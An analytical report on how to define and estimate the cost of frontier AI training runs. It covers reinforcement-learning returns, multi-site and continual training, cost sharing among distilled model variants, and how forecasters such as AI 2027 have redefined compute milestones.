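Poor returns to RL hardly mattered while it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, because a tenfold increase in RL added only 9% to training compute. Once RL equals pretraining in FLOP, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The dollar cost rises even more, from $722 million to about $5.8 billion, assuming 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and RL at 10% utilisation. If Ord is right, developers have good reason to increase RL more slowly and spend more on inference for customers. The cost of the largest run would then grow slowly even if total compute spending kept rising fast, which would be a reason to forecast the total instead.

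Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the better use of compute for tasks a model can already solve, but thinks Ord's estimate of the returns to RL is based on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points on an unlabelled scale. Epoch AI also notes that RL methods have improved, citing *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which a method called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO did. If OpenAI's methods improved by as much, the increase in compute needed to go from 20% to 80% would fall from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold.

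Epoch AI acknowledges that the ScaleRL experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while RL was such a small part of the cost, and that much of the later work went into new subjects instead of higher scores in mathematics and coding.

If Epoch AI is right about the returns, RL phases costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars could be worth the money, and the record cost of a run should keep rising. RL's growth would still eventually have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, which Epoch AI put at roughly fourfold a year in 2025.

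Newer research has not settled how quickly the returns fall. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for predicting a model's score from its RL compute. One has a ceiling:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute, M is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M yields 91% of the gain and a hundred times M yields 99%, so the second tenfold increase would rarely be worth its cost. In the other formula, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

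Both formulas fit the measured results almost perfectly. Their predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, while their predictions for coding and planning varied more. Developers are considering tenfold increases in compute, and this range is too short to choose between the formulas at that scale.

Studies of how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL also disagree. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that RL should receive a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining receives the most compute. Forecasters can't yet use either paper to determine how much of a $10 billion run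 would be RL.

### Which costs belong in the total

Forecasters who agree on the size and utilisation of an RL phase can still disagree about which related costs to count. If pretraining costs $160 million and RL takes a tenth as much computation at 10% utilisation, RL costs $56 million and the total is $217 million.

There is a strong case for counting the models that score attempts, because RL cannot continue without scores. If the $56 million covers only generation and updates, scoring in the same proportion as Xiaomi's would add $8 million. Some developers already count scoring. *Thomson* (2026) reports training compute using a method from the European Union's guidelines, and includes 32 chips that its developers reserved for a scoring model throughout each RL stage. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers publish how they divide RL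 compute between attempts, updates and scoring, as well as the total. Readers could then add or remove scoring.

The tasks also cost money. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell tasks, and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. One seller, Mechanize, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. Buying every task would therefore add 8% to 83% to the RL compute bill, or $5 million to $47 million in this example.

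Developers can spread the cost of training tasks over several models. Kourabi and Patel report that a replica website used for training typically costs about $20,000, and that developers buy it once and reuse it for later models. Charging the full price to the first run would overstate that run's cost. Forecasters should leave tasks out if they use run cost to measure computation, but should include at least a share if they use it to measure the price of competing at the frontier. The sums can be large. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments, the simulated settings for tasks.

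Synthetic data is harder to separate from the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create tasks automatically, in which an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the new task is to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and created harder ones throughout the RL run as the model improved. The computing for these tasks happened during the run, but a developer who had made them a month earlier could have counted it as data preparation. Developers also reuse successful attempts as training examples for later models, which raises the same question as a teacher model about how to divide the cost between models.

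The cost of synthetic data is just as open to interpretation. In 2025 Patel and Kourabi reported that at least one developer generated it on chips that served customers at busy times and otherwise stood idle. They described the computing as effectively free, because the developer needed the chips for peak demand anyway. At market rental prices, the same work could cost a lot. Counting it as free is reasonable only if the developer has no other use for the idle chips, which is harder to believe during the shortage of 2026.

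A failed attempt at a task belongs in the cost of the run, because GRPO learns by comparing failures with successes. A failed or abandoned RL run, by contrast, is closer to an experiment, and developers often omit it from the cost they report. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the RL run behind the released model, but leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs.

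Those omissions can be larger than the run itself. The ScaleRL project used more than 400,000 chip-hours, and its largest run took 100,000, so the other runs together used at least three times as much. In the example, the same proportion would add at least $169 million. That proportion is probably high for a commercial model, since the project's purpose was to compare methods.

| Cost added to the $217 million run | Addition | New total |
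|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | $8 million | $225 million |
| Tasks | $5–47 million | $221–264 million |
| Other RL runs | $169 million or more | $385 million or more |

Adding experiments, scoring and tasks brings the total to at least $398 million, nearly double the original figure. If run costs grow 3.5 times a year, a doubling moves the date of any milestone by less than seven months, but it could decide whether a particular run has reached $1 billion. Experiments are the largest of the three additions and the easiest to exclude by definition, because Denain and Wu's definition of a final training run already leaves them out. Scoring and tasks alone raise the total by 6% to 25%. If RL were as large as pretraining, the difference between 5% and 10% utilisation would change the total by much more.

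## Whether a run still has one site, a start and an end

Frontier developers now sometimes train one model in several data centres at once, which makes the run's cost harder for outsiders to estimate but no less well defined. Training that continues after a model's release is a bigger problem for the milestone, because forecasters have to decide which updates belong to the same run.

### How several sites train one model

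The usual way to train a model across several sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the system divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site calculates how the parameters should change to predict its share better. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for every parameter. The sites exchange gradients, average them and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

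How long the exchange takes depends on the connection's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its delay. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which processing a batch takes 4 seconds and exchanging updates over the public internet takes 60. The chips then work for 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25% of the time, and the run needs 16 times as many chip-hours.

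Private fibre-optic cables greatly reduce the loss. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run 100 times as large as Grok 4's, spread over 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so the delay is about 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient takes longer because the model has 72 trillion parameters. With a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

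Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, so the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

NVIDIA measured the loss of speed by training a real model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 chips in Chicago and then on the same number split between Chicago and a site in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across both sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. A 4% loss of speed would add about $7 million to the $160 million run in the earlier example. Uncertainty about utilisation at a single site affects the cost estimate far more. But NVIDIA sells the equipment, and its test used a small fraction of the chips in a frontier run.

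The loss also depends on what the sites send each other. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) compared exchanging gradients with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of the model in different places. With the connection restricted to a sixteenth of the bandwidth the chips could use, exchanging gradients was 28% faster for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. But for a model with 128 "experts", only some of which process each token, splitting the layers was 49% faster. These tests used 128 chips or fewer, but they show why forecasters can't apply one standard penalty for distance.

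### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can also train separately for many steps before they compare results. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy on different data, and the system then calculates:

combined change = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (a site's new parameters − the shared parameters at the last exchange)

M is the number of sites. A second optimisation step applies the combined change to the shared model, taking into account the direction of earlier changes. Every site then continues training from the updated model. If the sites in the internet example exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would train for 2,000 seconds between 60-second exchanges, and the chips would be busy 97% of the time instead of 6.25%. However, the sites' copies of the model could drift apart between exchanges and produce a worse model.

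A newer version from Google, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text. It sends the model in 24 pieces, one per step, while training continues. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, chips split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue.

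*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional exchanges. In separate experiments, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

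It is less clear how well the method works for much larger models, or after post-training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most research on DiLoCo compares pretraining losses, with little attention to performance after fine-tuning. Google's team found no harm to later post-training, but its benchmark comparisons only included models of up to 9 billion parameters.

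### GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and newer linked sites

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that OpenAI needed more compute than one cluster could supply, so "we had to go to multicluster training".

Google had already trained a language model across multiple data centres when Techzine called this unique, as far as it knew. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained Gemini Ultra this way. For Gemini 2.5, Google connected several groups of 8,960 chips each in different data centres and exchanged gradients at every step. Epoch AI describes these data centres as nearby buildings, so the run does not show how well the approach works over long distances.

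Google's chips spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The rest of the time was lost to hardware failures, which interrupted the run several times an hour. About half of the lost time went on automatically rearranging the work around failed chips, and half on rare cases where the rearrangement failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a similar figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. The largest Gemini 1.0 model also used several data centres, so training across more than one site does not by itself explain the difference.

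Meta has since trained at a similar or larger scale. Li and colleagues report that pretraining for Llama 4 used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, and that 11.3% of network traffic passed between buildings. Meta is now preparing for runs across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

Microsoft has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on the same training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that land and power shortages made a second location necessary. It describes what the sites can do but doesn't report a finished model trained across both. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single campuses, which are simpler to run, and to spread pretraining over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

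### Costing a run at several sites

A developer with complete records can still calculate what a distributed run cost:

cost = Σ (chip-hours at a site × price per chip-hour at that site)

If a run uses 50 million chip-hours at $2 each at one site and 30 million at $2.74 each at another, the chip-hours cost about $182 million in total, wherever the sites are. Mixing old and new chips, as Google did in some of its DiLoCo experiments, only adds terms to the sum.

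Outsiders have a harder time estimating the cost, because they often start from the size of a cluster. Epoch AI's $390 million estimate for GPT-4.5 relied partly on satellite images of one site in Arizona. If the estimate covered only that site, and a second site of the same size was used for the whole run, the true cost would be $780 million.

The size of a single cluster also used to put an upper limit on the cost of a run. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour costs $480 million, so a run on a cluster that size could not reach a billion dollars in that time. If a run can use all of a developer's chips, the limit is much higher. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and using all of them for 100 days at the same rate would have cost about $1.85 billion. The chips a developer uses may also belong to several companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*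 lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026.

Conversely, a huge data centre may carry out many separate runs. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The site's size therefore doesn't show whether it is being used for one very large run, many experiments or part of a run that also uses a site in Wisconsin.

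Even the number of chips may change during a run. Google tested adding spare chips whenever they became available, while keeping total computation fixed. When the extra chips temporarily quadrupled the number of sites, training took 62% as long. An outsider who multiplied the initial number of chips by the length of such a run would badly underestimate its cost. The developer's log of chip-hours would still be accurate, but someone would have to decide how to price chips that might otherwise have been idle.

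### How long a run can last

Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released after 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). On that trend, frontier runs would reach about nine months, the longest sensible length, in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029).

The limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain deadline. An early start gives the chips more time to work, but a late start makes each hour more productive. If progress is steady, the trade-off is:

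effective compute ∝ e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date)

Effective compute is greatest when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

In Epoch AI's updated estimates, algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With the same budget and deadline, an 18-month run would provide about 30% less effective compute than an 8.6-month run, which is roughly what a 100-day run would provide. Using the more recent figure of 49% a year for chip performance per dollar shortens the best length to eight months.

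The exact limit depends on what the developer can change during training. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and including them lowered the 2022 estimate from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. But a developer that can add newly bought chips during a run can benefit from a bigger budget without delaying the start. When Sevilla and colleagues allowed for this in May 2026, using their 2022 growth rates, the best length came to 10.2 months. They assumed that the training method stays fixed once a run begins.

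The calculation gives an upper limit, not a forecast of how long developers will train. A member of Epoch AI defended the argument this way in a reply to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, and said that other considerations also affect the length of runs. Competition is one, since a company whose rivals release models every few months may not want to wait nine months for its own.

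Reaching the limit would slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.8 times a year, but would have grown only 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted the same time. Cost growth would also slow, from 3.5 times a year to 2.5 (3.5 divided by 1.4).

If that slowdown began in May 2027, the projected $10 billion run would move from late 2027 to early 2028, and the $100 billion run from autumn 2029 to summer 2030. Developers could avoid some of the delay by using chips at more sites, so the limit on duration gives them another reason to connect data centres.

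Developers could also avoid training each new model from scratch. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* asked whether companies would move partly trained models to new hardware, and argued that long runs create strong incentives to reuse earlier models. A developer that keeps improving an existing model can adopt new chips and some new methods as they arrive. The argument for a nine-month limit then applies less well, because the run no longer needs a fixed end.

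### Models that keep training

Continual training means updating a model repeatedly after release instead of starting a new one. The term covers several practices, which affect the cost of a run differently.

In the most familiar case, a developer makes repeated releases from one base model by doing more post-training, as DeepSeek did with R1. This saves time because a large pretraining run can take months, as Epoch AI notes. Readers cannot tell from version numbers alone which of OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 share a base model.

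A developer can also return to pretraining, for example to add newer text or improve the mixture of data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base* describes an older model that NVIDIA pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with a different mixture. By the usual rule of thumb, the second phase added an eighth to the computation. NVIDIA treats the two phases as one pretraining of 9 trillion tokens, which is natural because it released the result as one model. It is less clear whether to count the phases as one run when they are a year apart, or when different companies pay for them, as with Cursor's Composer 2.

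Frequent updating from user interactions is the hardest practice to fit into the idea of a run. The developer of a coding assistant could record which suggestions programmers accept, then use those records to adjust the model every week or every day, so the model would never have a finished version.

Learning from users would also mix the cost of training with the cost of serving customers. In RL, a developer normally pays for the model's attempts at tasks, which made up 43.8% of the cost in Xiaomi's system. If customers' ordinary use of the product supplied those attempts instead, a $150 million RL update with the same cost breakdown would add only about $84 million to the training bill. The developer would still run the computation for the attempts, but would record the other $66 million as inference.

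### Three ways to count updates

Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a base model and then releases six updates that cost $150 million each, with each update starting from the previous version. The total is $1.3 billion, but the developer has carried out a billion-dollar run only if the base model and its updates count as a single run.

If the cost of each update is added to the cost of the base run, the total reaches $1 billion at the fourth update. If each update counts as a new run, the most expensive run is the $400 million base, and the developer never reaches the milestone. A third method adds up the cost of training one line of models within a year. The result then depends on the release schedule. The table shows this for updates released every two months, with each cost counted in the month of release.

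| Rule | Highest figure | When it reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | $1.3 billion | Fourth update |
| Cost per release | $400 million | Never |
| Cost per calendar year, base released in January | $1.15 billion | Fourth update, in September |
| Cost per calendar year, base released in July | $700 million | Never |
| Cost in any 12 months, base released in any month | $1.15 billion | Fourth update |

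Cumulative cost best describes what went into the model people are using, and some laws already count training compute in a similar way. But the total can only rise, so any model that is updated for long enough will eventually pass the milestone, even if its developer never makes the large, concentrated investment that the milestone originally indicated. The total also combines dollars from different years, which buy different amounts of computing.

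The cumulative rule requires a record of which model each update started from. If all six updates started separately from the original base, no single model's training would have cost more than $550 million, although the developer would still have spent $1.3 billion on the family. If customers supplied the attempts for RL, each update would add only $84 million, and six successive updates would bring the total to $906 million.

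Cost per release stays close to the original idea of one large investment, but it depends too much on how often a developer publishes. If the developer in the example combined all six updates into one release, that release would cost $900 million. Publishing the same work weekly would make each release look cheap. Data collection methods can also hide updates. One of Epoch AI's series on training run length excludes models fine-tuned from a base model, so it would omit a long sequence of such updates.

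Cost per year works better when updates are frequent, because it does not require a start or an end. Forecasters should use any 12-month period rather than a calendar year, so that it makes no difference whether the base is released in January or July. This rule measures the rate of spending, so if the same updates came four months apart, the highest 12-month total would be $700 million, even though the final model would have cost just as much to make. It also makes the milestone more like a forecast of annual compute spending, except that it still excludes experiments and serving customers. Developers would have to report that narrower figure separately.

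Cumulative cost is the better replacement for the cost of a single run when a developer updates a model occasionally, provided forecasters specify the base model and which updates count. If the model changes every day, only the yearly cost still measures how much the developer is currently investing in it.

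## How to divide shared training costs among model variants

Developers often release several related models close together. These variants may share a base model, a larger teacher model, synthetic data or simulated RL environments. The estimated cost of one variant therefore depends on how much of the shared cost is assigned to it, and that choice can change the estimate by a factor of 19.

### What developers disclose about three families

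In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had already described their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the same underlying model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the predecessors' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

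OpenAI's current family is harder to interpret. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times as much as Sol (Willison, 2026). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on training. Sol could be a smaller model with its own pretraining, a student of Astra, or a student of some larger model that OpenAI has not released, and the price gap is consistent with all three.

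More is public about the earlier GPT-6 Astra because the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of Astra's synthetic data, as did unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". The summary gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and contains no figures for compute or cost.

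Meta trained Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits "larger, stronger base models", so the two may or may not share one. Four weeks later, Meta released Muse Ember, which its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) prices at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. According to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), a software directory listing, Meta said Ember was the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full. That could mean Wonder Full wrote training examples for Ember, graded Ember's attempts during reinforcement learning, or both. Meta does not appear to have published the training cost of any of these models.

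### From one large computation to several products

The simplest way to get several products from one pretraining run is to fine-tune separate copies of a base model. The developer pays for pretraining once, then post-trains one copy as a general assistant and another as, say, a medical adviser. Each copy depends on all of the pretraining, but making one does not use up the base model.

In distillation, a student model with its own parameters learns from a teacher model. In the strict form, both models process the same text, and training adjusts the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. This normally requires access to the teacher's internal results. In a looser form, the student trains on text the teacher generated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that people often call this distillation too, though inaccurately. The looser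 form needs only the teacher's answers, so a company can use a rival's model as the teacher.

Distilled models can perform nearly as well as their teachers. Based on how fast OpenAI's "mini" models run, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

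The cost of running the teacher varies widely. Suppose a teacher has ten times as many parameters as its student and processes all of the student's training text. By the usual count of two operations per parameter per token to run a model and six to train it, running the teacher takes 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student, or 77% of the total. A developer can store the teacher's outputs and use them for several students, but the cost of running the teacher then becomes another shared cost to divide.

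Running the teacher costs much less when the student needs only a small amount of its output. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating them takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or $3,300 at 5% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on them costs about $1,200 at 35% utilisation. At the same hourly price, R1 itself cost about $5.9 million. Most of that is the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for the base model V3, which excludes earlier research.

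Distillation cost less than a thousandth as much as training the teacher, but the student gained much of the teacher's ability. A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. These students also started from Qwen2.5, a base model made by Alibaba, so the cost of distillation leaves out the large sums that DeepSeek spent training R1 and Alibaba spent training Qwen2.5.

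A developer can also use a model that it never releases to generate training data for the ones it sells. It might withhold a large model because serving it would be too expensive, or because releasing it would help competitors. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers could make it harder for rivals to distill their strongest models by reserving those models for themselves or for selected customers. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on users' own hardware, learned some of its skills from "a much larger teacher model", according to IT-Online. It is unclear from that description whether the teacher was a product or an internal model.

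### Three rules for charging the teacher

Suppose a developer spends $900 million on a teacher model that it never releases, then $50 million on each of three distilled models, for a total of $1.05 billion. The table shows what each released model costs under three rules.

| Rule | Cost of each model | Sum for the three models | Does a released model reach $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost (the student's own training only) | $50 million | $150 million | No |
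| Equal division of the teacher | $350 million | $1.05 billion | No |
| Teacher counted in full each time | $950 million | $2.85 billion | Yes, all three |

Marginal cost is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to add a fourth product. But it is a badly misleading measure of progress, because it leaves out the $900 million in shared training costs without which none of the models would exist in their present form.

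Equal division is the only rule under which the models' costs add up to what the developer spent, but each model's cost then depends on how many others there are. With two students, each costs exactly $500 million and reaches the milestone. If the developer then releases a third, the first two fall to $350 million each, and the milestone no longer counts as reached. This could easily happen in practice, since Meta plans to use Muse Wonder to develop further specialised models.

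Equal division has the same flaw when a company sells one model under two names, as Anthropic does. If a $900 million run produced such a pair, each would be assigned $450 million, and the choice to use two names would have kept the run below the milestone. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue is no better, because a model's share would change with sales. A student that earned half of its family's revenue would be assigned $500 million, but that figure would fall later if another student became more popular.

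Counting the teacher's full cost toward each model lets the models reach the $500 million milestone and gives a reasonable idea of the computation behind each one. It also counts the same $900 million three times. This doesn't affect whether any model has reached the milestone, but adding up the three costs would overstate the developer's spending by $1.8 billion.

A full count also needs a limit on how many generations of earlier models to include. GPT-6 Astra learned partly from GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was not a fine-tune of a prior model either, so it presumably has a large training cost of its own to add. It may also have had teachers. If every model had one teacher, from the previous generation, and cost 3.5 times as much as that teacher, including all earlier generations would raise a model's cost by 40%. If costs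 stopped growing, the total would still rise with each generation, without limit.

Synthetic data and RL environments require the same choice. If a developer spent $1 billion on environments and used them for four models, dividing the cost equally would add $250 million to the cost of each model, while counting it in full would add $1 billion to each.

### How Epoch AI counts shared training

Epoch AI uses different rules for different purposes. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once, which avoids inflating a company's total for final runs. They also leave out models that a company served directly to customers without a public release. They expect this to make little difference, because such models probably needed only a little extra training on a base that the company also used for public models.

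For individual models, Epoch AI's database comes closer to a full count. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that a model's training compute includes that of any pretrained base model it uses, and that fine-tuning compute has a separate column. Two models built on the same base can therefore both include the base's full training compute. In an analysis of trends in China and elsewhere, Epoch excluded separately fine-tuned versions of other models, such as the medical model Med-PaLM, to avoid counting the same training compute twice.

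These practices are compatible, but they depend on knowing which models share a base. In one version of its data, Epoch AI names a base model for 709 of 3,731 models (19%). It leaves the entry blank for the rest, either because they weren't built on an earlier model or because nobody outside the developer knows of one.

The database rule does not clearly cover teachers, because a teacher supplies training data and is not a component of the finished model. Epoch AI has left open whether a student's total should include its teacher's compute. The argument for including it is that the student might be much worse without the teacher. But a model's text can end up in many later models, including those of rivals, and charging its whole training cost to each of them would soon become absurd. A sensible record would list the two amounts separately, describing each student as a $50 million model with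 a $900 million teacher.

### Moving the milestone to the largest shared computation

Defenders of the single-run milestone can avoid dividing the cost by attaching the milestone to the largest shared computation, whether or not the developer releases the result. In the example, the cost of training the teacher reaches $500 million regardless of the number of students. The milestone would still indicate a large financial commitment.

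This definition is better than any of the three rules for dividing the cost, but it differs from the one used by Denain and Wu, who would count an unreleased teacher as other R&D. Final runs would then account for only $150 million of the $1.05 billion, or 14%. An outsider who knew only that percentage might think the developer had run thousands of small experiments, when it had actually done one enormous run.

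Forecasters would also have to decide whether to count failed runs. A $900 million run that produced a useless model, and so was not used to train any student models, would not be a shared computation, even though it required the same investment as a successful run. If the milestone is meant to measure investment, it should cover the largest run of any kind.

Outsiders may be unable to see the teacher's training run. A released model has a price, a speed and benchmark scores, which help researchers estimate its size, but an unreleased teacher may have no public figures for any of these. Epoch AI bases its counts of models above compute thresholds on publicly announced models, so they would omit a secret teacher. Outsiders also cannot tell from the size of a data centre whether such a model exists.

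The European summaries only partly fill this gap. The European Commission (2025) template requires developers to name the model they modified only if it was already on the EU market, so they need not list an unreleased base model there. A separate question covers unreleased models that generated synthetic data. In its answer to that question for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes what its internal models were used for but does not name them or give their sizes.

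Even for released models, it can be unclear whether one was the base for another. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna had a public summary in August 2026 but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI might not have needed to publish one for Sol if Luna was its base, but AIAL's researchers could not tell whether it was.

The size of a distilled model is only a rough guide to the size of its teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. But outsiders who have never tested the teacher don't know how much ability the student lost, so they can't calculate the teacher's size, let alone its training cost.

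A forecast about the largest training run, whether or not the resulting model is released, would be much easier to resolve as true than as false. One credible disclosure could show that a developer had spent $500 million on a single run, but to show that nobody had, forecasters would need access to the records of every developer that could afford it.

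## How forecasters and lawmakers have redefined their milestones

Anyone who writes a forecasting question or a law about AI training has to decide what counts as a run. Since 2021, forecasters and lawmakers have set milestones in dollars, FLOP, chips, gigawatts, capability scores and company revenue. Some of these choices came from changes in how developers train models, but others came from doubts about the electricity supply, missing data or political bargaining.

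### The training runs in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company through a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the training behind each one. The calculation starts from the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents:

training compute = world stock × company's share × share used for training × useful FLOP per chip per second × length of the period

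| Model | Training period | Share of the company's compute | Training compute (FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024–May 2025 | 40% | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025–February 2026 | 40% | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026–March 2027 | 36% | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | March–August 2027 | 24% | 10^28 more | 3 × 10^28 |
| Agent-4 | August–December 2027 | 20% | 10^28 more | 4 × 10^28 |

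Each "run" uses all the compute that the company devotes to training in that period, so the target is between a single run and a budget. Agent-3 and Agent-4 appear as additions because Dean expected no large pretraining runs in 2027, with post-training of the 2026 model taking 90–95% of training compute instead. The forecast's unit changed because Dean expected training practice to change.

The forecast also implies that the leading company would pass the milestone of a $10 billion run by March 2027. Dean gives two figures for that company's compute spending in 2026, $30 billion and $40 billion, and expects the money to buy about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Agent-2 would therefore cost $15 billion to $20 billion. That cost depends on how the company divides its compute, and Dean labels the section on that division a best guess, not an informed forecast.

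AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows how hard these runs are to check. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-1 was due to finish training in February 2026 with several times as much compute as any publicly known run. By that month, the graders judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Their best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide because companies disclose so little.

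Dean's forecast of the world's chip stock was much easier to grade. Dean predicted a total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were in operation. The forecast was therefore close on the chip stock, which outsiders can count, but its headline quantity was impossible to settle.

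AI 2027 had also anticipated training runs without an end. Its scenario for late 2025 called "finishes training" a misnomer because developers would keep updating their models. The graders thought this prediction was correct, since GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of one base model. Outsiders generally guess that they were, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### From effective compute to a capability score

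Earlier models of AI timelines, such as the one Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, estimated how much training compute human-level AI would need and when someone would pay for it. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model was developed from this approach and measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods.

In August 2026, the project changed the model, making the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) the default measure on its website in place of effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. First, calculating effective compute already requires a capability measure, because it depends on how much training different methods need to reach the same ability. Second, in response to the way developers now train models, they wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability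 "seems increasingly fraught".

Compute still drives the forecast, although the website now displays the result as an ECI score. The model calculates this score from effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points. It starts from a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year.
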